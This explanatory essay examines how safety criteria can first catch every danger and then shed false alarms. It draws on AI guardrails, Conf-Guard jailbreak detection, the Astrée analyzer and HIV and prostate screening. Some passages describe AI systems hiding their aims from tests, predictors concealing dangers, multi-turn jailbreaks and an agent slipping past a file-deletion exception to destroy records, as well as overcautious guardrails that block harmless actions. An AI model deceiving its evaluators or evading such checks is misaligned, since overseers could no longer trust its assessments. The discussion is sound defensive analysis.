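Other researchers have asked which kinds of AI could become dangerous. Many arguments about AI risk involve subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. Shimi wanted a definition of goal-directedness that made being highly goal-directed necessary, but not sufficient, for having such subgoals. A test that flagged every highly goal-directed system would then catch every system with these subgoals, though it might also flag systems without them.

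The definition would also flag many harmless systems. Shimi wanted it to cover an average chess player, who tries to win but isn't especially good at it, and a chess program like that is no threat to anyone. Shimi also required the definition to exclude some systems, since a category that includes everything is useless. Shimi meant these requirements to clarify a concept, not to design a filter, so they are an example of the misses-first order only in hindsight.

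To reduce the false alarms, researchers would have to learn which goal-directed systems develop dangerous subgoals, and for that they first need a way to measure goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no objective measure is possible. It examines a measure based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. A mouse scores higher if it heads steadily for cheese than if it wanders at random. But if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering is as good a strategy as any, so the mouse's behaviour can't reveal whether it is looking for cheese. Goals can also be hard to tell apart, since a tennis player who wants to win may behave just like one who wants to win by a certain margin.

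The most worrying errors in a misses-first test are low scores for dangerous systems. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. One moves away from it, perhaps because it has a poor sense of smell or because it is bluffing. An AI could similarly score low by hiding its aims.

Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside AI systems. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about whether researchers could detect goals in large models. A safety test might only need to detect that a system pursues goals at all, and some researchers look for signs of this in a network's activity instead of its weights.

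The criterion is therefore too strict because it misses a distinction. But even the first stage is unfinished, since nobody can yet reliably identify the systems the criterion should flag. Better measurement might also show that the criterion conflicts with usefulness. People want AI agents that can carry out long tasks on their own, and many such agents would presumably count as highly goal-directed.

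### Allowing only what is known to be safe

A designer can also forbid every action until someone has judged it safe. In *Let's Keep It Safe*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to make such judgements for an educational AI system, which must not teach students anything false or misleading. The system may take an action only in situations where the workers' answers or rules allow it. Mandel and colleagues mainly want to maximise "precision", which is the share of permitted cases that are safe, because "positive" means safe in their work. They treat the number of permitted cases as secondary. One minus precision is the share of permitted cases that are dangerous.

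In one version of their system, workers who say that an action is safe must write an explanation of at least eight words, while those who say it is unsafe don't have to write anything. This is meant to make careless workers forbid the action, since that is easier. In the experiments, new ways of filtering workers and asking for explanations did better than simpler methods. Letting workers write general rules, instead of judging one case at a time, raised precision and cost much less.

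The system is strict because it lacks human judgements, and people can supply more. A single rule can clear many false alarms, but a bad rule can let through many dangerous actions. Mandel and colleagues say which error they consider worse, but they don't argue that researchers should fix it first.

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose a broader veto. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property, protect people from interference. An AI would learn to predict whether a court would find that a plan violated such rights, and would discard the plan if so. A ban on any risk of a violation would paralyse the AI, because most actions carry at least a tiny risk. Bajgar and Horenovsky avoid this by making the penalty for a violation very large but finite.

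A finite penalty allows harmless plans but also some real violations, so it works like a change of threshold. Court rulings could also help refine the criterion, because judges often have to decide whether one right outweighs another, as when free speech conflicts with privacy. An AI could learn from these rulings which kinds of interference the law permits.

### Cautious bounds on harm

Bengio and colleagues designed a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI proposes and can reject it. This is difficult because nobody knows the true probability of harm. They compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories about the world, one of which is correct. If the members average their estimates of harm, those who are wrong may outvote the one who is right. But the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

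The highest estimate from every conceivable theory would block almost everything, so the guardrail considers only theories that are plausible given the evidence. It ranks theories by their current probability, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *I<sup>α</sup>* is the set of theories it keeps, then

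P(harm | true theory) ≤ max<sub>*i* ∈ *I<sup>α</sup>*</sub> P(harm | theory *i*).

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − *δ*, as long as *α* is less than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory. The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side is greater than a limit *C*.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, and an action's chance of causing harm under them is 0.1, 2 and 60 percent respectively. The average estimate, weighted by probability, is about 1.5 percent. With *α* = 0.05, the guardrail excludes the third theory and estimates 2 percent. With *α* = 0.01, it keeps all three and estimates 60 percent, so it may block a harmless action because of a theory that has only a 2 percent chance of being true.

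Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent that chose among 10 actions with unknown rewards. The test deliberately put safety and reward in conflict: if a reward was too high, the agent "died" and the episode ended. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting. The guardrail rejected almost every action when *α* was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When *α* was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average estimate.

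The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories, so the proof gives 95 percent confidence only if *α* is below about 0.00005. With larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm more often than the proof guaranteed, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50 percent chance of causing harm, a guardrail with a large *α* usually underestimated that chance.

The choice of *C* also matters. When *C* was 10 percent, even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die, because 25 actions at that level of risk carry a combined 93 percent chance of death.

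Bengio and colleagues then ask whether anyone can limit how much such a guardrail overestimates harm. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* also has this question first in its list of open questions. Bengio comes close to saying that reducing false alarms is the next stage, though the first stage is also incomplete, because the proof assumes exact probabilities and a real system would have to estimate them with a neural network that makes mistakes.

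More data can reduce the overcaution, because false theories that predict badly lose probability. But Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may wrongly predict that a harmless action is harmful and still fit any amount of data. If two theories differ only about an action nobody has tried, the AI can't find out which is right without trying it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour instead. In their experiment, better knowledge would help the agent avoid needless caution, but it would not make the highest rewards safe. Any refinement would also have to keep the proof valid.

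### A disinterested predictor

A guardrail offers little protection if the program that estimates harm has its own aims and hides dangers on purpose. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by training the program only to make predictions that fit the evidence. The training would not reward it for the effects of those predictions, which is what the paper means by "disinterested".

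Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much the answer would increase the risk of harm. It withholds the answer if

logit P(harm | answer released) − logit P(harm | answer withheld)

reaches a threshold, where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For small probabilities, this measures the relative increase in risk. A rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 scores about 0.70, and a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 scores about 0.69. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore block both answers, even though the second adds only a thousandth as much risk. Designers can avoid some of these false alarms by treating all probabilities below a certain minimum as equal, as the proposal allows.

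The predictor is meant to average over theories, so one pessimistic theory no longer decides the outcome. In the earlier example with three theories, it would estimate a risk of about 1.5 percent instead of 60 percent. But Bengio and colleagues give up the earlier guarantee about the true probability of harm. They now argue for safety only relative to what the evidence supports, and their argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data.

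Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

To define *R*<sub>shell</sub>, Bengio and colleagues group untrained predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> limits how many times larger training can make that share. They argue that both are small because a predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to cause a disaster. In their example, a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the predictor misjudged 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake independently had a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. But real mistakes may well have a common cause, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly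 compute either factor in practice.

The theorem does not limit how many harmless answers the system withholds. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that the predictor would become accurate with enough data and computing power, which should reduce false alarms, but that argument depends on assumptions they have not yet tested. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may be wrong if someone urgently needs medical advice. A designer who tolerates less risk must count more predictors as dangerous, which can weaken the theorem's bound. Bengio and colleagues describe this trade-off but do not resolve it.

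## Can false alarms be removed later without letting dangers back in?

Designers can remove false alarms without missing any more dangers if they can prove that each change is safe. Airbus engineers did this with Astrée, a program that checks flight software for certain errors, and ended with no false alarms. Most criteria for AI systems have no such proof, so their designers have to rely on testing. Testing can show that missed dangers are rare, but it can't rule them out, and it is much weaker evidence of how the criterion will hold up when someone is trying to get past it.

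### Combining two criteria

Suppose two criteria each flag every danger, and a designer decides to flag only the cases that both of them flag. Write *D* for the set of dangerous cases, and *A* and *B* for the sets that the two criteria flag. Neither criterion misses a danger, so *D* ⊆ *A* and *D* ⊆ *B*. Every dangerous case is therefore in both *A* and *B*, which means that

*D* ⊆ *A* ∩ *B*.

The combined criterion also misses nothing, and it can't raise more false alarms than either criterion does alone. How many it removes depends on how much the two criteria's false alarms overlap. In the 10,000-action example, the strict criterion flags 999 harmless actions. If a second criterion also flags 10 percent of harmless actions, but independently of the first, the combined criterion flags only about 100. If both flag the same harmless actions, it still flags 999.

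The proof requires both criteria to use the same definition of danger. If each criterion is sound only under certain assumptions, the combination is sound only where both sets of assumptions hold.

The result is different if the second test sometimes clears a danger. Suppose the first criterion flags every danger, and a second test re-examines the flagged cases and keeps 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The combined sensitivity is

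1.0 × 0.95 = 0.95.

With ten dangerous actions, the second test has a 40 percent chance of clearing at least one. Five such tests in a row would catch only about 77 percent of dangers if their mistakes were independent. Doctors take this kind of risk when they follow a screening test with a confirmatory one. If the first criterion is imperfect too, the result depends on whether the tests miss the same dangers. Tests that catch 90 and 95 percent of dangers on their own will catch between 85 and 90 percent when used in sequence.

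A hand-written exception, such as the earlier one for newly created scratch files, carries the same risk. The criterion will miss any danger in the exempted set, so someone has to prove or test that the set contains none.

### How Astrée works

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began developing Astrée in 2001. It looks for run-time errors in C programs, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array or computing a number too large to store. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether such an error is possible. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée therefore flags every possible error and occasionally flags one that can't happen. Many commercial bug finders instead miss some errors.

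Astrée checks a program without running it. It computes a range for each variable that is certain to include every value the variable can take, but may include others. Computer scientists call this over-approximation. If the range for a divisor excludes zero, the division is safe. Otherwise, Astrée raises an alarm, which is false if the divisor can never be zero.

Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, give a simple example of how the extra values arise. A variable *X* is between 0 and 1, and the program replaces it with *X* − 0.2*X*, so the result must be between 0 and 0.8. An analyser that works only with ranges subtracts something between 0 and 0.2 from something between 0 and 1 and gets a range of −0.2 to 1, because it doesn't keep track of the fact that both numbers come from the same *X*. If the program then divides by *X*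 + 0.1, the analyser will raise a false alarm, because its range for the divisor is −0.1 to 1.1, which includes 0, instead of 0.1 to 0.9.

Astrée avoids this false alarm by simplifying the expression to 0.8*X* before it computes the range. Computers round their results, so the simplified expression may give a slightly different answer from the original. Astrée adds a margin for rounding and uses the simplification only when the original calculation can't cause an error.

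### From 1,200 alarms to 11

Blanchet and colleagues improved Astrée by making many repairs like this one. They ran it on a program, picked a false alarm and worked backwards to find where the analysis had lost information. Sometimes Astrée could have recorded the missing fact but had calculated too loosely, so they tightened the calculation. When it had no way to express the fact, they added a new "abstract domain", a way of describing sets of values.

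| Abstract domain | What it records | Example of a false alarm it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | How a variable compares with the number of clock ticks so far | Overflow of a counter that rises at most once per tick |
| Octagon | Limits on the sum or difference of two variables | Overflow of a variable that always stays below another |
| Ellipsoid | An elliptical region that contains a digital filter's last two outputs | Overflow of a filter whose output can't grow without limit |
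| Decision tree | How numbers depend on true-or-false variables | Division by *X* after an earlier test has ruled out zero |

The ellipsoid domain shows how much a good description can help. Flight software often smooths its sensor readings with a filter. Suppose each new output is 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus an input between −1 and 1. If an analyser records only that earlier outputs were between −*M* and *M*, the smallest range it can guarantee for the next output is −(2.2*M* + 1) to 2.2*M* + 1. This range grows at every step, so the analyser ends up with an infinite range.

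Let *X* be the latest output and *Y* the one before, and consider the quantity

*Q* = *X*<sup>2</sup> − 1.5*XY* + 0.7*Y*<sup>2</sup>.

Blanchet and colleagues show that, apart from rounding, each step of such a filter satisfies

√*Q*<sub>new</sub> ≤ √0.7 × √*Q* + 1.

If the filter starts at zero, √*Q* can never exceed 1/(1 − √0.7), or about 6.1. That keeps *X* between about −13.8 and 13.8, so *X* can't overflow.

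Adding a domain can't hide an error, for the same reason that combining two sound criteria can't. Each domain computes a set that includes every value the variables can take, so the overlap of these sets includes them too. A badly chosen setting can waste time or cause false alarms, but it doesn't cause missed errors. On one program, for example, Astrée tracked 2,600 groups of variables with the octagon domain, but only 400 made the analysis more precise. The team could safely drop the rest, which helped cut the analysis of their largest program from 100 minutes to 40.

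Blanchet and colleagues started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. If an alarm had been genuine, they would have wasted time trying to eliminate it, but no sound refinement could have removed it.

A single repair typically removed dozens or hundreds of false alarms, because one imprecise range can make many later ones imprecise. On the main program studied, which had 132,000 lines, false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions. École Normale Supérieure reports that Astrée first reached zero false alarms in November 2003, on the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340.

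### The last alarms at Airbus

Two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, later tried to remove the false alarms for another flight control program themselves. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, they report that the first analysis of its 200,000 lines produced 467 alarms. To prove that the program had no run-time errors, they had to account for every alarm, and checking alarms by hand is slow and error-prone.

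In *Astrée*, a companion paper, Delmas and Souyris trace many of the alarms to a routine that made variables' ranges grow enormously. To analyse a loop, Astrée enlarges each variable's range in jumps until another pass through the loop no longer changes it. In this routine it jumped too often, so a range of about −5,000 to 6,700 grew some 200-fold, and a second use of the routine stretched it to the largest number the program could store. The engineers had no setting that would fix this, so Astrée's developers added one, after which 327 alarms remained.

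Many of those alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries were always more than 1 apart, so the difference could never be zero. But Astrée analysed all positions in the table at once, and its analysis did not preserve which entries were neighbours. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position separately, and the number of alarms fell to 11.

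Some of the remaining alarms were genuine. One concerned code that checks whether either of two inputs is below 25 and, if not, divides by their sum. The inputs come from hardware and can change at any moment, so both could fall to zero between the check and the division. A reviewer in a hurry might well have written an exception for this alarm, because the check seems at first to rule out division by zero.

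Another genuine alarm was about a constant too large for its variable. Most compilers handle this the way the programmer probably intended, but the C standard doesn't specify the result. Souyris and Delmas suggest a way to rewrite the constant, although the engineers could have called the alarm false by loosening the definition of an error. They report that the work ended with no false alarms.

Wrongly dismissing a genuine alarm could also have hidden other errors. After raising an alarm for an error with unpredictable effects, Astrée continues only with the cases in which that error doesn't happen. For example, if *X* is a whole number from 0 to 10 and two lines in a row divide by *X*, Astrée raises an alarm for the first line but not the second, because the program can reach the second line only if *X* isn't zero. This is one reason Airbus investigated every alarm.

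Users can also weaken the proof by giving Astrée false information. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues (2010), in *Astrée*, describe a directive that lets a user state a fact about the program. Astrée relies on the fact without proving it, but issues a warning if it can prove the fact false. Another directive gives the range of an input. In their example, a user removes a false alarm by stating that a switch has only eight positions. If engineers later fit a switch with 300 positions and forget to update the directive, Astrée will miss the resulting overflow. Kästner and colleagues therefore tell users to recheck these statements, all of which Astrée lists in its report, whenever the program changes.

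### Why it worked for flight software

The C standard, the properties of the computer and the programming guidelines gave Astrée's designers an exact definition of the run-time errors they were looking for, so nobody had to label borderline cases. Shimi and Hubinger had no comparable definition of deception. But a precise definition can also be narrow. Flight software could steer an aircraft in the wrong direction without making a run-time error, and Souyris and Delmas point out that their proof doesn't show that the program is safe.

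The programs were also very similar to one another. A tool had generated most of their code from engineering diagrams, they didn't allocate memory while running, and they repeated one cycle at every clock tick. This let the developers build domains for a few common patterns, such as digital filters. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms for 10 to 20 percent of a program's basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that even at a rate of 5 percent, checking the alarms by hand for a program of a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years.

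Airbus had a strong reason to persist because it needed a proof, and a shorter list of bugs would not have been enough. Delmas and Souyris add that the customer has to show the developers detailed examples of its software, and the developers have to keep adapting the analyser. A change to the software can make the analysis too imprecise again, but as long as the stated assumptions hold, this causes more false alarms rather than missed errors, so users will notice.

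Progress was slower outside this family of programs. In *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs*, Miné (2012) extended Astrée to programs in which several tasks run at once and share memory. Miné tested it on an aviation program of 1.7 million lines with 15 such tasks. The program also formatted text, sorted lists and communicated over a network, which Astrée's domains had not been designed for. Over 18 months, the number of alarms fell from 12,257 to 2,136, or about one for every 800 lines. Miné had not yet investigated some of these. The analysis also relied on a 2,500-line hand-written model of the operating system, and a mistake in that model could have hidden errors.

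### Testing a criterion without a proof

A designer who has no proof can test a criterion on known dangers. Suppose the criterion misses a share *p* of all dangers. The probability that it still catches *n* independent test cases in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

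The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3.

| Known dangers tested, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the criterion misses just one of 300 dangers, the limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

These results apply only to the criterion that the designer tested. Each later change that clears more cases could let a danger through, so the designer has to test again. Reusing the same dangerous cases in the new test is risky, because designers who know them may, even without meaning to, choose changes that happen to handle them.

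Repeated testing makes a bad criterion more likely to pass, even when every test uses new cases. A criterion that misses 1 percent of dangers has about a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 300 dangers. If a designer tries 20 different changes, each of which would produce such a criterion, the chance that at least one passes is 63 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all 20 results together, the designer would need about 600 dangers per test, or 12,000 in total if every test uses new ones. Astrée's developers could add any number of domains without this testing, because each came with a proof.

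Reviewers would learn little about whether a change is safe by reading a few hundred of the alarms it would remove. If they read 300 and find no danger, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the removed alarms are dangerous. But only about 1 percent of all the strict criterion's alarms are dangerous, so this would barely show that the change is better than removing alarms at random.

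### Fixing the miss rate in advance

Designers can also choose an acceptable miss rate first, then try to reduce false alarms without exceeding it. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) do this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for systems that warn drivers and robot operators of danger. They give false alarms lower priority because an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience.

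The method needs a score for how safe each situation looks, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. Suppose the designer has 49 examples of dangerous situations. The system flags every new situation that looks no safer than the safest-looking of the 49. When a new danger arises, there are 50 dangerous situations in total, and each is equally likely to look the safest. The system misses the new danger only if it looks safer than the other 49, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 50, or 2 percent.

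More generally, the system can ignore the safest-looking examples when it sets its threshold. If *M* is the number of known dangers and *ε* is roughly the share it ignores, then

P(miss | danger) ≤ *ε* + 1/(*M* + 1).

The calculation assumes that the old dangers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This is a weaker assumption than independence. The base rate can also change without affecting the calculation, because the threshold depends only on the dangerous examples.

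Luo and colleagues tested the method on recordings of real traffic, using roughly 50 to 70 dangerous examples to set the threshold. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and on one of the two sets of recordings, the false alarm rate was well below 1 percent. They also tested it on a simulated robot that picks up objects, counting a failure to pick one up as the danger. With *ε* at 5 percent, the system missed 5 percent of failures and raised false alarms for 11 percent of successes. With *ε* at 10 percent, it missed 10 percent of failures and raised false alarms for 4 percent of successes.

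They then replaced the robot's score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system raised false alarms for 90 to 95 percent of successes. The guarantee therefore holds however bad the score is, and a better score reduces false alarms. This follows the misses-first order closely, except that the designer accepts a small miss rate instead of aiming for none. Each new score needs a new threshold, which the designer should set using dangers that were not used to develop the score.

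For a miss rate of 5 percent, the method also needs at least 20 known dangers, and with fewer it flags everything. Luo and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. If a system sets its threshold only by ranking the scores of *T* dangerous examples, and guarantees a miss rate of at most *ε* whatever the scores are like, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + *T*)*ε*. With nine examples and a 5 percent limit on misses, the false alarm rate is at least 50 percent.

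The 2 percent miss rate that 49 examples can guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the designer might have collected. Some sets produce a threshold that is too lenient, and if the examples are independent, there is a 5 percent chance that the system's true miss rate is above 5.9 percent. A designer who wants confidence in one particular system still needs the 3/*n* bound, which leaves open a miss rate of about 6 percent after 49 passed tests.

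The guarantee is also an average over different kinds of danger. If one danger in ten occurs in the rain, a system that misses half of those and none of the others still has a miss rate of 5 percent. Luo and colleagues suggest that future work could provide separate guarantees for conditions such as rain. They also note that misses may occur together, which matters more to a company with a large fleet than to a single driver.

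Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, apply the same idea to chatbots. Some users try to "jailbreak" a chatbot, or get it to produce content that its safeguards should block, and they may spread the attempt over several harmless-looking messages. Conf-Guard updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation if the score falls to a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold using malicious conversations marked to show where the jailbreak happens. Conf-Guard is guaranteed to stop at least a chosen share of such conversations before the user sees an unsafe answer. They point out that a system could meet this guarantee by ending every conversation before it starts. They reduced wrongful refusals by combining existing jailbreak detectors with a measure of how unusual a conversation is.

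### Unfamiliar cases and attackers

Both the 3/*n* bound and the conformal guarantee depend on future dangers resembling the known ones. When they don't, missed dangers and false alarms can increase at once. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) gives an example using probes, small programs that predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. The probes were meant to accept no more than 30 percent of incorrect answers. On new tasks, they accepted 25 percent on average, but the 80th percentile was 47 percent. The thresholds were also so strict that the probes rejected many correct answers.

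Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new examples when conditions change, which is practical if about 50 dangers are enough. Another method, conformal decision theory, makes a system more cautious after bad outcomes and less cautious after good ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it because it limits risk in the long run without assuming that future cases resemble past ones. But the system has to find out about the dangers it missed, and people often don't notice those. A limit on the long-run average also offers little protection if a single miss could be catastrophic.

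Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose their cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is realistic if a company picks attackers at random from a pool and hires them to do their best. That describes a test well, but people who attack a chatbot after its release may use methods that nobody in the pool thought of. Suppose a safeguard stops 95 percent of attacks. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92 percent chance of getting through at least once. If others then copy the successful attempt, the safeguard will stop less than 95 percent of the attacks it faces, even if it still stops 95 percent of those in the original test.

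An attacker can also exploit the changes that reduced false alarms. For example, the exception for scratch files may be safe in ordinary use, but a system trying to destroy records could move the only copy into a new file and then delete that file. A test on past deletions wouldn't include this trick if no system had previously had a reason to try it.

A sound criterion doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers every case that satisfies the assumptions, including the ones an attacker would choose. An attacker has to break an assumption instead, for example by feeding the flight software Astrée analyzed a sensor reading outside the range the engineers stated.

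## What does medical screening show about the order?

Medicine is an easier setting than chatbot defence for fixing misses before false alarms, because it doesn't face attackers looking for ways around the test. Doctors have also used sensitive tests on millions of people and followed some of them for decades. This order works well for HIV. For prostate cancer, a blood test led to many needless biopsies and diagnoses, and the scan that now prevents many of them came about 30 years later. In Japan, screening for a childhood cancer found many more tumours without clearly saving lives.

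### A sensitive HIV test, then a more specific one

Laboratories usually test for HIV in two steps. Everyone gets a screening test that rarely misses an infection, and anyone who tests positive then gets a confirmatory test to identify false alarms. According to *Repeated false reactive ADVIA centaur® and bio-rad Geenius™ HIV tests*, sensitivity matters more than specificity in the screening test because its main purpose is to rule out infection reliably.

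*A Human Immunodeficiency Virus Screening Algorithm* gives an example from Japan, where HIV is rare. Between 2004 and 2006, two maternity hospitals in the Tokyo area screened 6,461 pregnant women. The test flagged 27, of whom only one had HIV:

precision = 1 / 27 ≈ 3.7%

false alarm rate = 26 / 6,460 ≈ 0.4%

Nearly all the alarms were false because infection was so rare, as in the earlier example of spies and polygraph tests.

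The researchers then ran a different test on the 27 flagged samples. It flagged only the infected woman, so precision rose to 100 percent, and more elaborate laboratory tests gave the same results. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A test that wrongly confirmed 10 percent of false alarms would still have about a 6 percent chance of clearing all 26 of them, and one infected woman is too few to estimate how often the test would miss a real infection.

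In a larger programme, the gain in precision from a confirmatory test depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first test. At the Japanese rates, a million women would include about 155 with HIV and 4,024 with false alarms. If the confirmatory test caught every infection and wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false alarms, 40 false alarms would remain and precision would be 79 percent. If 10 percent of the false alarms had a cause that misled both tests, about 400 would remain and precision would be 28 percent.

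Such shared causes exist. *HIV serology false positivity among expatriates from Africa* describes 11 people in Oman who falsely tested positive on several screening tests and the confirmatory test. In Canada, a man who took anabolic steroids also got false positives on both screening and confirmatory tests, and spent months on HIV drugs he didn't need.

A confirmatory test can also wrongly clear an infected person, and the sequence used in the United States guards against this. The screening test detects antibodies and p24, a viral protein that appears before antibodies do. The confirmatory test detects only antibodies, so it can miss a recent infection. When the two disagree, the laboratory tests for the virus's genetic material before clearing anyone. *Spectrum of false positivity* describes one case in which this sequence correctly identified a false alarm, and another in which it would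 have led to two wrong diagnoses.

The order works for HIV because a confirmatory test already exists and doctors use it before starting treatment. The 26 women in Tokyo had an anxious wait, but they would have fared much worse if their doctors had started treatment after the screening test, or if no confirmatory test had existed.

### PSA tests and biopsies

Prostate cancer screening starts with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate. Cancer can raise a man's PSA level, but so can an enlarged or inflamed prostate. Doctors traditionally followed a high reading, usually above 3 nanograms per millilitre, with a biopsy of 10 to 12 samples spread across the gland. Wallström, Jäderling and colleagues call this approach "blind" in *Ongoing and completed clinical trials on prostate cancer screening using MRI* (2026), because the needle could miss an important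 tumour and hit a small, harmless one.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, estimated in *Prostate Cancer* (2012) that about 80 percent of high PSA readings were false alarms at the usual thresholds. Over ten years, 15 to 20 percent of men would have a reading that led to a biopsy. About a third of men who had a biopsy suffered pain, fever, bleeding or another problem that they considered moderate or major, and about 1 percent needed hospital care.

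Treatment after a cancer diagnosis often did more harm than the biopsy. Nearly 90 percent of American men with cancers found through PSA testing had early treatment with surgery, radiation or hormone-blocking drugs. Up to 5 in 1,000 men died within a month of surgery, and at least 200 to 300 in 1,000 had lasting problems such as incontinence or impotence after surgery or radiation. The USPSTF estimated that PSA testing led about a million additional American men to have surgery, radiation or both between 1986 and 2005.

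Like HIV screening, PSA screening had a second step from the beginning, in this case a biopsy. A confirmatory HIV test shows whether a patient is infected, which determines whether they need treatment. A biopsy could show that a man had cancer, but doctors could not reliably tell whether that cancer would ever hurt him.

### When the disease is real but harmless

A high PSA reading in a man without cancer is a false alarm. When screening finds a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, doctors call it overdiagnosis. The man does have cancer, but he can only lose by finding out. Detecting cancer more accurately won't help him and may lead to more cases like his.

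Harmless prostate cancers are very common. Autopsies of men who died of other causes, cited in USPSTF's *Prostate Cancer* (2018), found prostate cancer in more than 20 percent of those in their fifties and more than 33 percent of those in their seventies. An American man's lifetime risk of dying of the disease was only 2.5 percent. In a study cited in the 2012 recommendation, biopsies of men regardless of PSA level found cancer in nearly 25 percent. At these rates, a test that caught every cancer would flag about 250 men in 1,000, although only about 25 of the 1,000 would ever die of prostate cancer.

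Doctors usually cannot tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because a man who does well after treatment might have done equally well without it. Researchers instead compare screened and unscreened groups. If screening only found cancers earlier, the unscreened group would eventually have as many diagnoses as the screened group. A difference that persists for decades suggests that some of the cancers would never have been found without screening. The 2018 recommendation estimated that 20 to 50 percent of men with cancers found through screening may be overdiagnosed.

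Whether overdiagnosis counts as a false alarm depends on the definition of danger. An overdiagnosed man's positive test is correct if the danger is any prostate cancer, but a false alarm if the danger is only cancer that would cause harm. The polygraph examiners at the Department of Energy made their test look better by counting minor infractions as successes. Prostate researchers made PSA testing look worse when they narrowed their target to "clinically significant" cancer, because many of the test's apparent successes then counted as mistakes.

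### Changing advice, and a trial that took 23 years

In 2012 the USPSTF recommended against PSA screening for all men. It judged that screening prevented at most one prostate cancer death per 1,000 men over 10 to 14 years, and that this benefit did not outweigh the harms. The panel named several possible fixes, including raising the PSA threshold and treating fewer men immediately, but considered none of them proven.

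In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force partly reversed its advice against PSA screening for prostate cancer. It recommended that men aged 55 to 69 decide for themselves after discussing the benefits and harms with a doctor, and continued to advise against screening from age 70. By then it estimated that screening 1,000 men prevented about 1.3 deaths from prostate cancer over 13 years, and about three cases of the cancer spreading to other parts of the body. A large American trial had found no reduction in deaths, but many men in its control group had been given PSA tests anyway.

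More men were also choosing active surveillance, in which doctors monitor a low-risk cancer with repeated tests and offer surgery or radiation only if it changes. Among American men with low-risk cancer, the share who chose it rose from about 10 percent in 2005–2009 to 40 percent in 2010–2013. Surveillance makes overdiagnosis less harmful, though it doesn't prevent it, because a flag leads to more checks instead of immediate treatment, as in HIV testing. Some patients still have to go through repeated biopsies.

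Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, argues that the 2018 reversal was based on limited new data. But he reports that in later trials, immediate surgery or radiation did not improve survival over 15 years compared with active surveillance. This strengthens the case for screening, because much of the treatment that made screening harmful was unnecessary.

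The best evidence on deaths comes from a European trial that began in 1993. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, report its final results for 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 in eight countries. The researchers randomly assigned men to receive either repeated offers of PSA testing or no invitation. After a median of 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13 percent lower in the invited group (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 20 percent), an absolute reduction of 0.22 percentage points. The invited group still had 30 percent more prostate cancer diagnoses.

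The balance improved as the trial went on. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the nine-year figures, which count men screened and treated, while the later figures count men invited and additional men diagnosed.

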